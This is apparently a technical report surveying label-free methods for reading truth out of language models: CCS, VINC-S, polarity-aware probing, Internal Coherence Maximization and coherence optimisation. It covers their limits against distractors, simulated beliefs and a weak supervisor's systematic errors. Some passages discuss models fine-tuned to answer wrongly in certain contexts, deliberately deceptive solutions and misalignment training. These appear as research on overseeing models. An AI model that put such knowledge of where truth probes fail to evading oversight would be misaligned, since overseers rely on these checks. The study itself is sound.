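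The method assumes that the averages contain no information about the right answers. Laurito and colleagues write that this seems to hold in practice but may need more study. The assumption could easily fail for film reviews, because both texts in a pair contain the review, and a model may represent its sentiment in both. If the clusters separated good reviews from bad ones, each cluster would have only one right answer, and normalisation would remove the information about truth. The same could happen by chance in very small clusters. The minimum size was five pairs, and if the right answers are random and balanced, one in 16 clusters of that size has the same right answer for every pair.

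Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalisation on their mathematics problems that include a professor's opinion, and it did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA. This may be because the professor names a different number in each problem, so clustering would have to detect whether that number matches the first or the second solution. Alice's opinion was expressed in one of two fixed phrases, which would be easier to find by clustering.

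Cluster normalisation also doesn't solve the problem of choosing a prompt. Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiment with three templates on CommonClaim, a set of statements that includes many common misconceptions. CCS averaged 66% with the default template, 73% with the literal one and 76% with the professor one, and cluster normalisation changed each figure by at most one point. Logistic regression scored 81% with all three. On this data set, the longer templates seem to have made truth more prominent without giving a linear probe more information about it.

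### Agreement between paraphrases

A second approach uses the fact that rewording a statement doesn't change whether it is true. This excludes the labelling based on letter counts. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters and "Is a cat a mammal?" has 13, so the labelling gives them opposite answers.

EleutherAI built this condition into VINC-S, which stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. The method needs several paraphrases of every question. For a direction of length 1, let a and b be the average positions of a question's "Yes" texts and "No" texts over all its paraphrases. VINC-S looks for the direction with the highest value of

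α[Var(a) + Var(b)] − 2γCov(a, b) − βV + σS

Here V measures how much the positions vary between paraphrases, and S, which requires labels, measures how far apart the average true and false examples are. The weights α, β, γ and σ set the importance of each term. If α and γ are equal and the other two are zero, the method is PCA on the differences between the averaged texts. For any choice of weights, the best direction is the top eigenvector of a single matrix.

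Suppose a direction represents the letter-count labelling, and the "Yes" texts of two paraphrases lie at 1 and −1. Their average is 0, so they add nothing to the variance term, and the difference between them increases the penalty V. If another direction represents someone's opinion about cats, both paraphrases might lie at 1, so their average is 1 and there is no penalty. Paraphrase invariance therefore excludes features of the wording but still allows features of the meaning, including opinions and the sentiment of a COPA choice. It also allows "Banana" if the same word follows every paraphrase of a question.

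EleutherAI tested VINC-S on models fine-tuned to make systematic errors on mathematics questions whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". Mallen and Belrose (2023) had created these models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, which showed that simple probes could still recover the right answers in the "Bob" contexts, even on problems harder than those in the probes' training data.

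The version of the benchmark that EleutherAI used has 12 tasks. Probes learn from easy questions in contexts that mention "Alice", where the model answers truthfully, and face harder questions in contexts that mention "Bob". With one style of paraphrase, the average AUROC over all layers was:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best settings of VINC-S | 0.648 |
| Difference of means, using labels | 0.630 |
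| PCA on the averaged contrast pairs | 0.611 |

The best settings come from a search over many combinations of weights, so part of their small lead may be luck. These settings all included the variance term and left out negation consistency, which lowered the score averaged over all layers. Paraphrase invariance helped slightly at most. EleutherAI concluded that the results did not show a convincing improvement, and the published comparison doesn't include CCS itself.

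The contrast-pair methods may have been hurt because the probes read activations at the proposed answer, while fine-tuning had trained the models to behave differently at the end of the question. EleutherAI also suggests retesting paraphrase invariance on more capable models, which may represent paraphrases more consistently.

### Agreement between a statement and its negated form

CCS creates opposites by changing the answer from "Yes" to "No", but another way is to add "not" to the statement itself. A probe for truth should give "Cats are reptiles. Yes" about the same output as "Cats are not reptiles. No". *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* measures this agreement with polarity-aware CCS (PA-CCS).

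The probe is an ordinary CCS probe trained on pairs of statements, one "safe" and one expressing a harmful claim, such as a stereotype. The main data sets are:

- *Mixed*, with 622 pairs, in which some opposites use "not" and others are independently worded.
- *Not*, with 625 pairs, in which one statement is always the other with a negation.

A control data set replaces "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". The study covers 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters, including GPT-2, DeBERTa, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

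Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the probe's outputs on the safe statement followed by "Yes" and "No", and u⁺ and u⁻ for its outputs on the harmful one. The first metric, polar consistency, compares outputs that should be equal:

PC = ½[(s⁺ − u⁻)² + (s⁻ − u⁺)²] · sign(s⁺ − u⁺) · sign(u⁻ − s⁻)

Despite its name, it is best when close to zero. It is negative when the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts disagree about which statement the probe favours. The second metric, the contradiction index, is high when the probe accepts or rejects both statements:

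CI = s⁺u⁺ + s⁻u⁻

The first three rows of the table are examples from the paper, and the last is an extra case:

| Case | s⁺ | s⁻ | u⁺ | u⁻ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Favours the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Inconsistent | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Rejects every text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

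The metrics barely distinguish a probe that favours the safe statement from one that favours the harmful one, and they give perfect scores to a probe that outputs 0 for everything. The study therefore also reports how accurately the probe separates safe from harmful statements, which requires labels. Among the larger models, 28% of layers reached at least 75% accuracy on the two main data sets. The median contradiction index at that level of accuracy was 0.41, compared with 0.50 for a probe that always outputs 0.5. If the outputs are perfectly consistent, an index of 0.41 corresponds to fairly uncertain values of about 0.71 and 0.29.

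On the larger models, switching from negated to mixed pairs changed polar consistency by 0.03 and the contradiction index by 0.07 on average. Replacing "not" with "ttt" changed them by 0.27 and 0.32. The probes were therefore responding to the negation and not just to an extra word.

This control is useful because a meaningless feature can satisfy the polarity condition. "Not" has three letters, so adding it to a statement always switches the letter count between even and odd. A labelling based on whether the count is even or odd therefore reverses under negation, just as truth does. Adding "ttt" would also reverse this labelling, so a letter-count probe would score the same on the control data.

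PA-CCS evaluates probes and does not add the polarity condition to their training. Its stated goal isn't to improve their performance, and it includes no test with distractors. As a training condition, polarity would exclude a "Banana" labelling if the same word followed both the statement and its negation, since both would then get the same label. It would not exclude a probe that tracks whether people would approve of a claim. Someone who accepts a statement will usually reject its negation, so approval would satisfy the condition as easily as truth.

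### Every possible world passes

More logical rules would exclude more labellings, but only up to a limit. The following argument is this report's own. Suppose a labelling marks every sentence as true or false, rather than giving it a probability, and must respect "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". Then it marks "A and B" as true exactly when it marks both parts as true, and similarly for the other words.

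A set of m basic statements is logically independent if the truth values of some never determine the truth value of another. For such a set, any choice of labels for the basic statements is allowed, because each choice is a row in a truth table. The rules then determine the label of every compound statement, so exactly 2^m labellings remain. Philosophers would call each one a possible world, a complete and consistent way things could have been.

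For m = 3, let A be "Cats are mammals", B "Paris is in France" and C "Cairo is in Spain". Eight labellings satisfy all the rules:

| World | A | B | C | A and B | B or C | If A then C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | true | true | true |
| 2 (actual) | true | true | false | true | true | false |
| 3 | true | false | true | false | true | true |
| 4 | true | false | false | false | false | false |
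| 5 | false | true | true | false | true | true |
| 6 | false | true | false | false | true | true |
| 7 | false | false | true | false | true | true |
| 8 | false | false | false | false | false | true |

Three basic statements can form 256 compounds with different meanings, or 128 pairs of opposites. Negation consistency requires only that one statement in each pair be labelled true and the other false, which allows 2^128 labellings, or about 3 × 10^38. Adding the rule for "and" reduces these to eight. The rules for "or" and "if … then" exclude no more, because both can be expressed using "not" and "and".

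One of the excluded labellings reverses every label in the actual world, world 2. In world 2, A is true and C is false, so "A and C" is false. The reversed labelling makes A false but C and "A and C" true, which breaks the rule for "and". Burns and colleagues' check with conjunctions relies on this violation, which occurs only when the conjunction joins a true statement to a false one. "A and B" would not rule out the reversed labelling, because A, B and "A and B" would all be false, which is consistent with the rule.

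But world 7 also gives each basic statement the opposite of its actual label, and it satisfies every rule. It differs from the reversed labelling only in the compounds, where its labels follow correctly from the false labels of the basic statements. The conjunction rule therefore excludes the labelling that reverses every label, but it doesn't identify the actual world.

Choosing among the eight worlds takes three bits, which is the information in the labels of A, B and C. Once we have those labels, we can use logic to label any number of compounds, but we can't get the original three labels from logic alone. Facts that link the statements reduce the number of possible worlds a little. If we add D, "Cairo is in Egypt", there are 16 worlds, and 12 remain after we require that Cairo isn't in both countries. But somebody has to know that fact about geography and supply it.

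Allowing probabilities doesn't help either. Any weighted average of the eight worlds also satisfies the laws of probability, so infinitely many probability assignments are consistent.

### Simulated people

As with the two theorems, a labelling threatens the method only if the model represents it. A model has no obvious reason to represent most possible worlds, but it has a good reason to represent those that match what people believe. World 1, for instance, matches the beliefs of someone who is right about cats and Paris but thinks Cairo is in Spain.

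Farquhar and colleagues expect that stronger conditions could exclude trivial distractors such as "Banana" and "Shed". But their main argument against future methods is that any condition coherent beliefs must satisfy will also hold for the beliefs of a coherent person the model simulates. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, famous people and followers of various superstitions.

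In their forum post, Farquhar and colleagues extend the argument to systems far more capable than people. Such a system might simulate another superintelligence, or an agent almost identical to itself that is wrong about the question under investigation. Working out what would follow if one were wrong is a common way of reasoning, so the second case is less contrived than it sounds. Most of the team think there is about a 70% chance that unsupervised consistency methods will not directly help with alignment, and an over 95% chance that CCS will not. They also acknowledge having no solid evidence that models contain many features of this kind.

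The argument is strongest for perfectly coherent people. Real people contradict themselves, so a strict test might exclude many simulated beliefs, but it might also exclude the model's own knowledge. In a footnote, Farquhar and colleagues doubt that even a very powerful system would have mostly coherent probabilities, because computing them is too hard. A test loose enough to accept the knowledge of an imperfectly coherent model would also accept the simulated beliefs of imperfectly coherent people.

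There is some evidence that models represent a character's beliefs separately from the facts. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B short stories in which a character may miss an important event, in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. If Noor doesn't see the swap, "the pitcher contains oat milk" is false in the story but true according to Noor.

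Zhu and colleagues used labeled data to train probes on each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up the attention in a layer. Many heads contained information about what was true in the story. Probes on most heads did no better than guessing at what the character believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers reached over 80% accuracy.

The model also seems to use these representations. Shifting the activations along a direction for "true for the character, false in fact" raised its accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 33% to 66%, but lowered its accuracy on questions about true beliefs from 95% to 85%. Shifting them along a random direction had almost no effect.

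Logical conditions can't rule out either viewpoint in Noor's story, since each is consistent. However, the experiment covers beliefs about a few events in a short text, so it doesn't show that models store the whole worldviews that would make the number of candidates large.

### Could a model store its own knowledge differently?

The strongest reply is that a model might store its own knowledge in a structurally different way from the beliefs it attributes to others, and a search could target that difference in addition to logical consistency. Farquhar and colleagues find this moderately plausible and say that a demonstration of the mechanism would substantially change their minds. They tried to think of a property that would distinguish an agent's own knowledge but couldn't find one.

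Zhu and colleagues found that far more heads represented the facts of the story than the character's belief. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that representations of the all-knowing view also stay fairly stable when the prompt changes, while those of other people's beliefs are sensitive even to irrelevant changes. One possible condition is therefore that a direction be widespread across heads and stable across prompts. But the survey also reports that representations of belief become more reliable with model size and instruction tuning, so this difference may shrink. The all-knowing view in these stories is also a reader's view of what the text states, which may differ from what the model has learned about the world.

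Role-play provides a more direct test. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures. They used truth probes trained with labels to score false claims that those figures would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true statement scores 1.

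With only a prompt, the model gave answers that fitted the character's identity every time, but its representation of truth changed little. More intensive training had larger effects:

| Training | Rise in the probe's score for false claims | Share of false claims the model defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers given in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Character training, which also teaches a worldview | 0.12 | 62% |
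| Training that makes a model broadly misaligned | 0.28 | 56% |

The last row concerns harmful falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities, instead of outdated beliefs.

The results for prompting support the reply, because the model could speak as Aristotle while a separate direction still classified Aristotle's errors as false. Mallen and Belrose's recovery of right answers in "Bob" contexts also supports it. But the separation wasn't complete, because the role-play methods had different effects on the scores of false claims the character would have believed and those of other false claims. After fine-tuning in character, the claims the character would have believed scored 0.43, not far below the midpoint. Fine-tuning had raised them by only 0.05, so they started at about 0.38, which suggests that the probe partly responds to whether people have ever believed a claim.

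A search could turn this finding into a condition by requiring a probe's answers to stay the same whichever character the model plays. That would exclude "the current speaker would agree with this" but not "Aristotle would agree with this", because Aristotle's view of a claim is the same whoever is speaking. "Modern experts would agree with this" would also meet the condition, and it would be hard to distinguish from truth on any question that people can check.

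The reply also assumes that the model has a view of its own. A reader of Farquhar and colleagues' post argued that a model like Chinchilla, trained only to predict human text, contains nothing but simulations of people. The nearest thing to its own knowledge would be an average of human opinion, which it adjusts to fit the writer it is predicting. By this argument, a search of the middle layers might find the average before it is adjusted, but that average would include the errors most people share.

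## Searching for coherent labels in place of coherent directions

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) looks for consistency among labels instead of among activations. It searches for true-or-false labels for a set of claims such that a language model can easily predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other. The model then learns from these labels, either through ordinary training or as examples in its prompt. Collin Burns, Fabien Roger, Sam Marks and others introduced ICM in 2025 in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*.

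### The two parts of the score

The first part of the score is mutual predictability. To compute it, ICM leaves out the label of one claim, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the probability the model gives to the missing label. It does this for every claim and adds up the logarithms:

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled claims)

Here xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ its label and D the labelled set. The second part, I(D), counts contradictions, using simple rules such as "two different answers to the same sum cannot both be true". The total score is

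U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The penalty is needed because giving every claim the same label makes each label very easy to predict.

The paper illustrates the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

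Exactly one of claims 1 and 2 should be true, and likewise for claims 3 and 4. The probabilities in this table are invented, and α is 1:

| Labels of claims 1–4 | Contradictory pairs | Probability of each label given the others | Mutual predictability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0 | 0.90 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| true, false, true, false | 0 | 0.60 | −2.04 | −2.04 |
| false, true, true, false | 0 | 0.40 | −3.67 | −3.67 |
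| true, true, true, true | 2 | 0.95 | −0.21 | −4.21 |

The formula counts each contradictory pair in both orders, so the last row loses 4 points. Four of the 16 possible labellings are logically consistent, including the exact reverse of the right one. ICM can tell the right labelling from its reverse because its labels are the words "True" and "False", whose meanings the model has already learned. CCS has no such link between its outputs and their meaning.

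The experiments started with α = 50, which gives contradictions little weight in the score. By the published formula, the all-true labelling would then score −14.3, higher than the correct labelling's −21.1. The search therefore repairs contradictions directly instead of relying on the penalty.

### A search over four claims

The number of labellings doubles with every claim, so ICM can't try them all. It builds up the labelled set one claim at a time, in a way modelled on simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck. With the four claims and α = 1, a run might go like this:

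1. **Start with random labels.** The experiments began with eight, but one is enough here. Claim 1 happens to get "true", which is wrong. If the model gives that label a probability of 0.3, the score is −1.20.
2. **Pick another claim.** Unlabelled claims with a logical connection to a labelled one are up to 100 times more likely to come next, so the search probably picks claim 2. Having seen claim 1 marked true, the model marks claim 2 true as well.
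3. **Repair the contradiction.** The search compares "true, false" with "false, true" for the two claims. The second option scores higher, with both labels at a probability of 0.8 and a total of −0.45.
4. **Accept or reject.** The score has risen from −1.20 to −0.45, so the search keeps the new labels, and the wrong starting label is gone.
5. **Repeat.** The model marks claim 3 false. All three labels now have a probability of 0.85, and the score falls slightly to −0.49. The search accepts a change of Δ in the wrong direction with probability e^(Δ/T), where the temperature T starts at 10 and gradually falls. For such a small drop, the probability is over 99%.
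6. **Finish.** The model marks claim 4 true, which raises each label's probability to 0.9 and the score to −0.42.

The search can also revisit claims it has already labelled. In a test on TruthfulQA with Llama 8B, starting from entirely wrong labels lowered the final accuracy only moderately.

### Results with and without human labels

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 models trained only to predict text, with 8 billion parameters for mathematics and 70 billion for the other tasks. ICM labelled between 2,048 and 2,560 training examples for each of the three main data sets. GSM8K contains solutions to school mathematics problems, and Alpaca contains pairs of chatbot replies, one of which is more helpful and harmless than the other. In a fourth task, the model had to pick which of two blog posts was written by a man.

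| Data set | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Blog authors | not tested | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The reference labels are the correct ones, except for Alpaca's, which come from one human annotator per example. On the blog posts, five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so ICM brought out an ability that training on their labels would have obscured.

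The comparison with CCS is less informative than it looks, because CCS fits a linear probe while ICM used its labels to train the whole model. In a January 2026 follow-up, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried a linear probe inspired by mutual predictability. It performed about as well as CCS, which suggests that much of ICM's lead comes from training or prompting the model rather than from a better criterion for truth.

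In another test, the ICM team added random errors to the correct labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's. Models did worse with these labels than with ICM's. The team suspects that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the errors in ICM's labels follow a pattern that also fits this understanding, which would make them harder to notice than random ones.

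In the largest experiment, researchers trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of replies by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. This required a faster version of the method, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and relabels the rest. The researchers used the labels to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then trained the assistant against it for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with a reward model trained on high-quality human labels.

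A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus rated the two assistants about equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. But the reward model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained without them, and on two difficult test sets it reached 66% where most of the others were near chance. The assistants' similar ratings also depend on the production reward model, which may share some of the other two reward models' preferences.

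*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a task designed to make ICM fail. The "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The researchers conclude that ICM can't elicit a concept that isn't already "salient", or prominent, in the pretrained model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), which applies ICM to moral judgments, notes that it is unclear how far moral values meet this condition.

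### Which parts of ICM are needed

Shrivastava and colleagues found that much simpler methods do almost as well on the same data sets. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between its direct answers and its answers after many correctly labelled examples. The random labels carry no information about the right answers, but the examples still show the model what kind of task it is. Bootstrapping, which uses the model's predictions from one round as examples in the next, closed 83–100% of the gap when combined with a step that fixes contradictions.

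This makes ICM's results weaker evidence for its score. Neither method maximises mutual predictability directly, although bootstrapping may increase it as a side effect. In the original experiments, removing logical consistency reduced accuracy moderately on TruthfulQA, while on Alpaca the search almost always ended by giving every claim the same label.

Another problem with the TruthfulQA result is that the 90.9% score isn't fully unsupervised. Shrivastava and colleagues report that the consistency rule used the correct labels to decide which answers had to agree. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, so the rule required all four to have the same label. A model that could label only London correctly would therefore label the other three correctly too.

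They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search finished 256 examples. They would have needed correct labels to identify the peak and stop there.

### Does the arbitrary-features objection carry over?

Full logic rules out no possible world, and ICM's logical rules are weaker than full logic. With 1,000 pairs of opposite claims, 2^1000 labellings contain no contradiction. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* acknowledges the objection by Farquhar and colleagues that many prominent features can satisfy logical consistency, and presents mutual predictability as the answer.

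Mutual predictability excludes most of these labellings. If someone labels 1,000 pairs by tossing coins, seeing 999 of the results doesn't help to predict the last one beyond what logic requires. According to the theorems on CCS, though, a coin-toss labelling has the same loss as the truth. A labelling scores well under ICM only if it follows a rule that the model can infer from examples.

But truth isn't the only such rule. An idealised model could divide all its initial probability among three rules for the labels, as shown below. If there are enough claims to tell the rules apart, the model can identify the rule from any set of labels that follows one of them. It can then predict each missing label with certainty, so all three labellings have a mutual predictability of zero, the highest possible value.

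| Rule behind the labels | Initial probability | Mutual predictability | Log₂ probability of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 60% | 0 | −0.74 |
| Most people believe the claim | 39% | 0 | −1.36 |
| The claim has an even number of letters | 1% | 0 | −6.64 |

In this idealised case, truth again scores the same as any arbitrary feature whose rule the model can learn. Real models are less certain and learn natural rules from fewer examples, which gives those rules an advantage in the score. The search also begins with very few labels, when the model's initial expectations matter most. In the poem experiment, "the poem mentions the sun" may have been easy to learn from a complete set of labels, but nothing at the start of the search suggested that rule.

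ICM's success therefore depends on an inductive bias, as CCS's does. ICM's bias is more plausible because it comes from what the model has learned about the words in the task, whereas CCS's bias favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. But ICM's bias still gives no reason to expect it to select true labels over those that fit a popular misconception or a coherent character's worldview. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trains models to avoid contradictory probabilities and likewise calls coherence necessary but not sufficient for knowledge.

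### When coherence recovers the right labels

The last column of the table is a quantity that Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, call coherence. They compute it by predicting each label from the earlier ones only, instead of from all the others:

χ = Σ log₂ P(yₙ | xₙ, labels of claims 1 to n − 1)

By the chain rule of probability, this sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set of labels. Its negative is the number of bits needed to encode the labels using the model's predictions. Maximising coherence therefore means finding the set of labels with the shortest encoding. Qiu and colleagues argue that ICM's score is close to this sum when adding more examples barely changes the model's predictions.

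Unlike mutual predictability, coherence breaks the tie between the three rules, but it uses the model's initial probabilities to do so. If we swapped the 60% and the 39%, the most coherent labels would match popular belief. Coherence recovers the right labels exactly when the model assigns its highest probability to the complete set of right labels.

Qiu and colleagues state a weaker condition, that the right set of labels takes fewer bits than an average set drawn from the model's own distribution. They warn that the method may otherwise select labels that are coherent but false. However, meeting this condition doesn't guarantee that the right labels take the fewest bits. Suppose a model gives a probability of 40% to the labels that match popular belief, 30% to the right labels, and 1% to each of 30 other labellings. The right labels take 1.7 bits and the average is 3.0 bits, so the condition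 holds. But the labels that match popular belief take 1.3 bits, so maximising coherence would select them.

Qiu and colleagues' formal guarantees apply when some correct labels are available. If a method chooses answers by their fit to N labelled samples and by their coherence, then with probability 1 − δ its accuracy is at least

1 − √[(4B + 2log₂e + 2log₂(1/δ)) / N]

where B is the number of bits the right answers take. The bound shows why a model that already finds the right answers probable should help, but it is very loose. If a model gives each of 1,000 right answers a probability of 0.87, B is about 200. Even with 1,000 labelled samples, the guaranteed accuracy at 95% confidence is only about 10%.

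Qiu and colleagues also prove that, for a related worst-case bound, the best choice of model is the one closest to the process that generates the right answers. They stress that this doesn't show that coherence beats other methods in practice. For the case without a separate term for labelled accuracy, they offer a conjecture and a heuristic argument, assuming that the model's earlier training has already supplied the supervision.

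Their experiments gave mixed results. In one, GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to hard mathematics problems, and a model with only 0.6 billion parameters scored them. The small model assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored each solution alone. But when it scored solutions to related problems together, the honest ones raised each other's probability more than the deceptive ones did. Coherence thus revealed errors that the small model missed in single answers.

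In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrote its answers to 12 scientific and four emotional questions while seeing its other answers. Over 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers took on the style of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis in the language of sacred invitations. Qiu and colleagues chose this set-up because it showed the effect most clearly, and they measured style rather than correctness. Still, the answers became more alike in a way unrelated to truth.

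Pushing coherence further can also reduce accuracy. On school mathematics, the method raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 25% to an average peak of 46%, but accuracy had fallen to 36% after 40 rounds. As with ICM on Alpaca, someone without the correct answers would not know when to stop.

### Stress tests with a more prominent feature

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues published data sets with planted and natural distractors, which test what happens when another feature competes strongly with truth. They ran bootstrapping instead of ICM because it needs much less compute and often produces labels of similar accuracy. No method received information about which distractors were present or how many answers were correct, although the probes were again scored using the better of their two possible signs.

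When the prompt asked whether the political statements were left-wing, every method correctly followed political leaning more closely than factual correctness. When the prompt asked about factual correctness instead, bootstrapping, CCS and ordinary PCA still followed political leaning more closely. A clear description of the task was therefore not enough for these methods to select the right concept. Bootstrapping did better on the online comments, where the prompt asked about sexual explicitness. Among the methods that didn't use correct labels, only bootstrapping followed explicitness more closely than toxicity.

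The results were less uniform in the tests with unbalanced data. One task was to spot malicious computer commands in examples of ten steps each. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 on the 8-billion one.

On mathematics, CCS and PCA became significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct, but did as well as with balanced data, or better, when all the solutions were incorrect. The difference is surprising, because subtracting the group means should remove truth in both cases, and Canavan and colleagues don't explain it.

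The last test mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the solutions and middling scores to the opinions. Canavan and colleagues computed the share of the total variance in scores that came from differences among the mathematics solutions. This share is 50% if a method treats both kinds of text alike, and close to 100% if it gives all the opinions the same middling score. Every method without correct labels for the task stayed below 60%, even though some ranked the mathematics solutions with an AUROC above 0.8.

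CCS had partly learned to separate mathematics from politics. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Those labels follow a rule that the model can easily infer from examples, so they would probably also score well on mutual predictability, even though the questions have no true answers.

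## What a consistency test can and cannot detect

A label-free test would be most useful when a strong model has learned from a weaker supervisor and nobody has the correct answers, the situation weak-to-strong experiments imitate. The model may have worked out the right answers, learned to predict the supervisor's answers, or done both. A probe that finds either set of answers can be perfectly consistent.

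### A supervisor that forgets to carry

Suppose a weak model labels 1,000 questions such as "Is 27 + 48 = 75?" but never carries a digit when it adds. Here it adds 7 and 8, writes down the 5 and drops the 1, so it gets 65. This mistake doesn't affect its labels on 800 of the questions. On the other 200, it rejects 100 correct sums and accepts 100 incorrect ones. A much stronger student model then trains on these labels.

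One probe on the student's activations might track whether the sum is correct, and another whether the supervisor would accept it:

| Question | Truth probe: "Yes" text | Truth probe: "No" text | Supervisor probe: "Yes" text | Supervisor probe: "No" text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is 12 + 31 = 43? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is 27 + 48 = 75? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Is 27 + 48 = 65? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each probe's two outputs sum to one on every pair, and the smaller is always 0, so both probes have a CCS loss of zero on all 1,000 questions. Adding the CCS loss to ordinary training on the supervisor's labels would not favour the truth probe either. The truth probe disagrees with 200 of those labels and the supervisor probe with none, so the supervisor probe would have the lower total loss however heavily the CCS loss was weighted.

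It matters that the errors are systematic. If the supervisor had made mistakes on 200 random questions, a probe could copy them only by memorising them, and we would not expect it to be consistent on new questions. Forgetting to carry is a simple rule, and a student that has learned to predict the supervisor may represent it because it helps predict the supervisor's answers.

Even stronger rules may not expose the mistake. Addition without carrying gives the same result in any order or grouping. For example, 27 + 48 + 15 comes to 70 whichever two numbers the supervisor adds first, although the right answer is 90. Subtraction without borrowing also reverses it, since 27 + 48 gives 65 and 65 − 48 gives 27 again. The supervisor has to accept that 7 + 8 = 5, which breaks the rule that adding a positive number makes a number larger. But that rule is a fact about numbers rather than a law of logic,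 so somebody has to know it and supply it.

The loss might at least show that a student's answers are changing. In weak-to-strong experiments, students often improved at first and then began to copy the supervisor's errors. If the outputs on the 200 disputed questions pass through 0.5 during this change, the average loss rises from 0 to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 and then falls back to 0. The rise wouldn't show whether the right answers came before or after it.

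### Why failing is more informative than passing

Exactly one text in a contrast pair is true, so a probe that rates both as true or both as false must be wrong about one of them. We can detect this error without knowing which text is true. If it happens on 150 of the 1,000 pairs, at least 150 of the 2,000 ratings are wrong. But a probe that rates every pair consistently may be wrong about none of the texts, about 400 of them like the supervisor probe, or about all 2,000.

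A probe that outputs accurate probabilities of truth must be consistent under negation, but a probe can be consistent without tracking truth. Suppose that before the test we think there is a 40% chance that a probe tracks truth, a 40% chance that it tracks the supervisor's verdict, and a 20% chance that it tracks nothing coherent. If the probe would fail only in the last case, a pass raises the first two probabilities to 50% each. The pass is some evidence that the probe tracks truth, but equally good evidence that it tracks the supervisor's verdict.

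A failed test shows that the probe hasn't found a coherent belief, but another layer or direction may contain one. The probe's answers may also be mostly right, as they were for some of Roger's high-loss probes.

The same asymmetry applies to tests of what a model writes. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, can predict a model's answers to many prompts. In one task, the model decided whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. For each of 500 patients, they used 16 prompts, which asked for probabilities, yes-or-no decisions, or bets at stated odds. The other tasks concerned hidden roles in the game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments.

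They inferred the belief z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision j, the formula was

log-odds of "yes" = αⱼ + βⱼ · log-odds of z

where αⱼ and βⱼ describe how the model responds to that prompt. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked a pair of cases correctly 80–95% of the time. For less capable models they were much worse, and allowing two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

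The poor results for weaker models are evidence against the view that they have one stable belief about each case. The good results for stronger models show that their answers are consistent, but not that the beliefs are correct. A model that consistently answered as a mistaken doctor would score just as well.

### What a few checked answers add

Independently checked answers can distinguish between labellings that a consistency test cannot tell apart. In the arithmetic example, the truth and the supervisor's labels differ on 20% of the questions, and one correct check on any of these is enough to choose between the two labellings. If people check 14 questions chosen at random, the probability that none of them is a disputed question is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%.

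If two labellings differ on a share d of the questions, the chance that n random checks all miss the differences is (1 − d)ⁿ. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 14 checks when d is 20%, 59 when d is 5%, and 299 when d is 1%.

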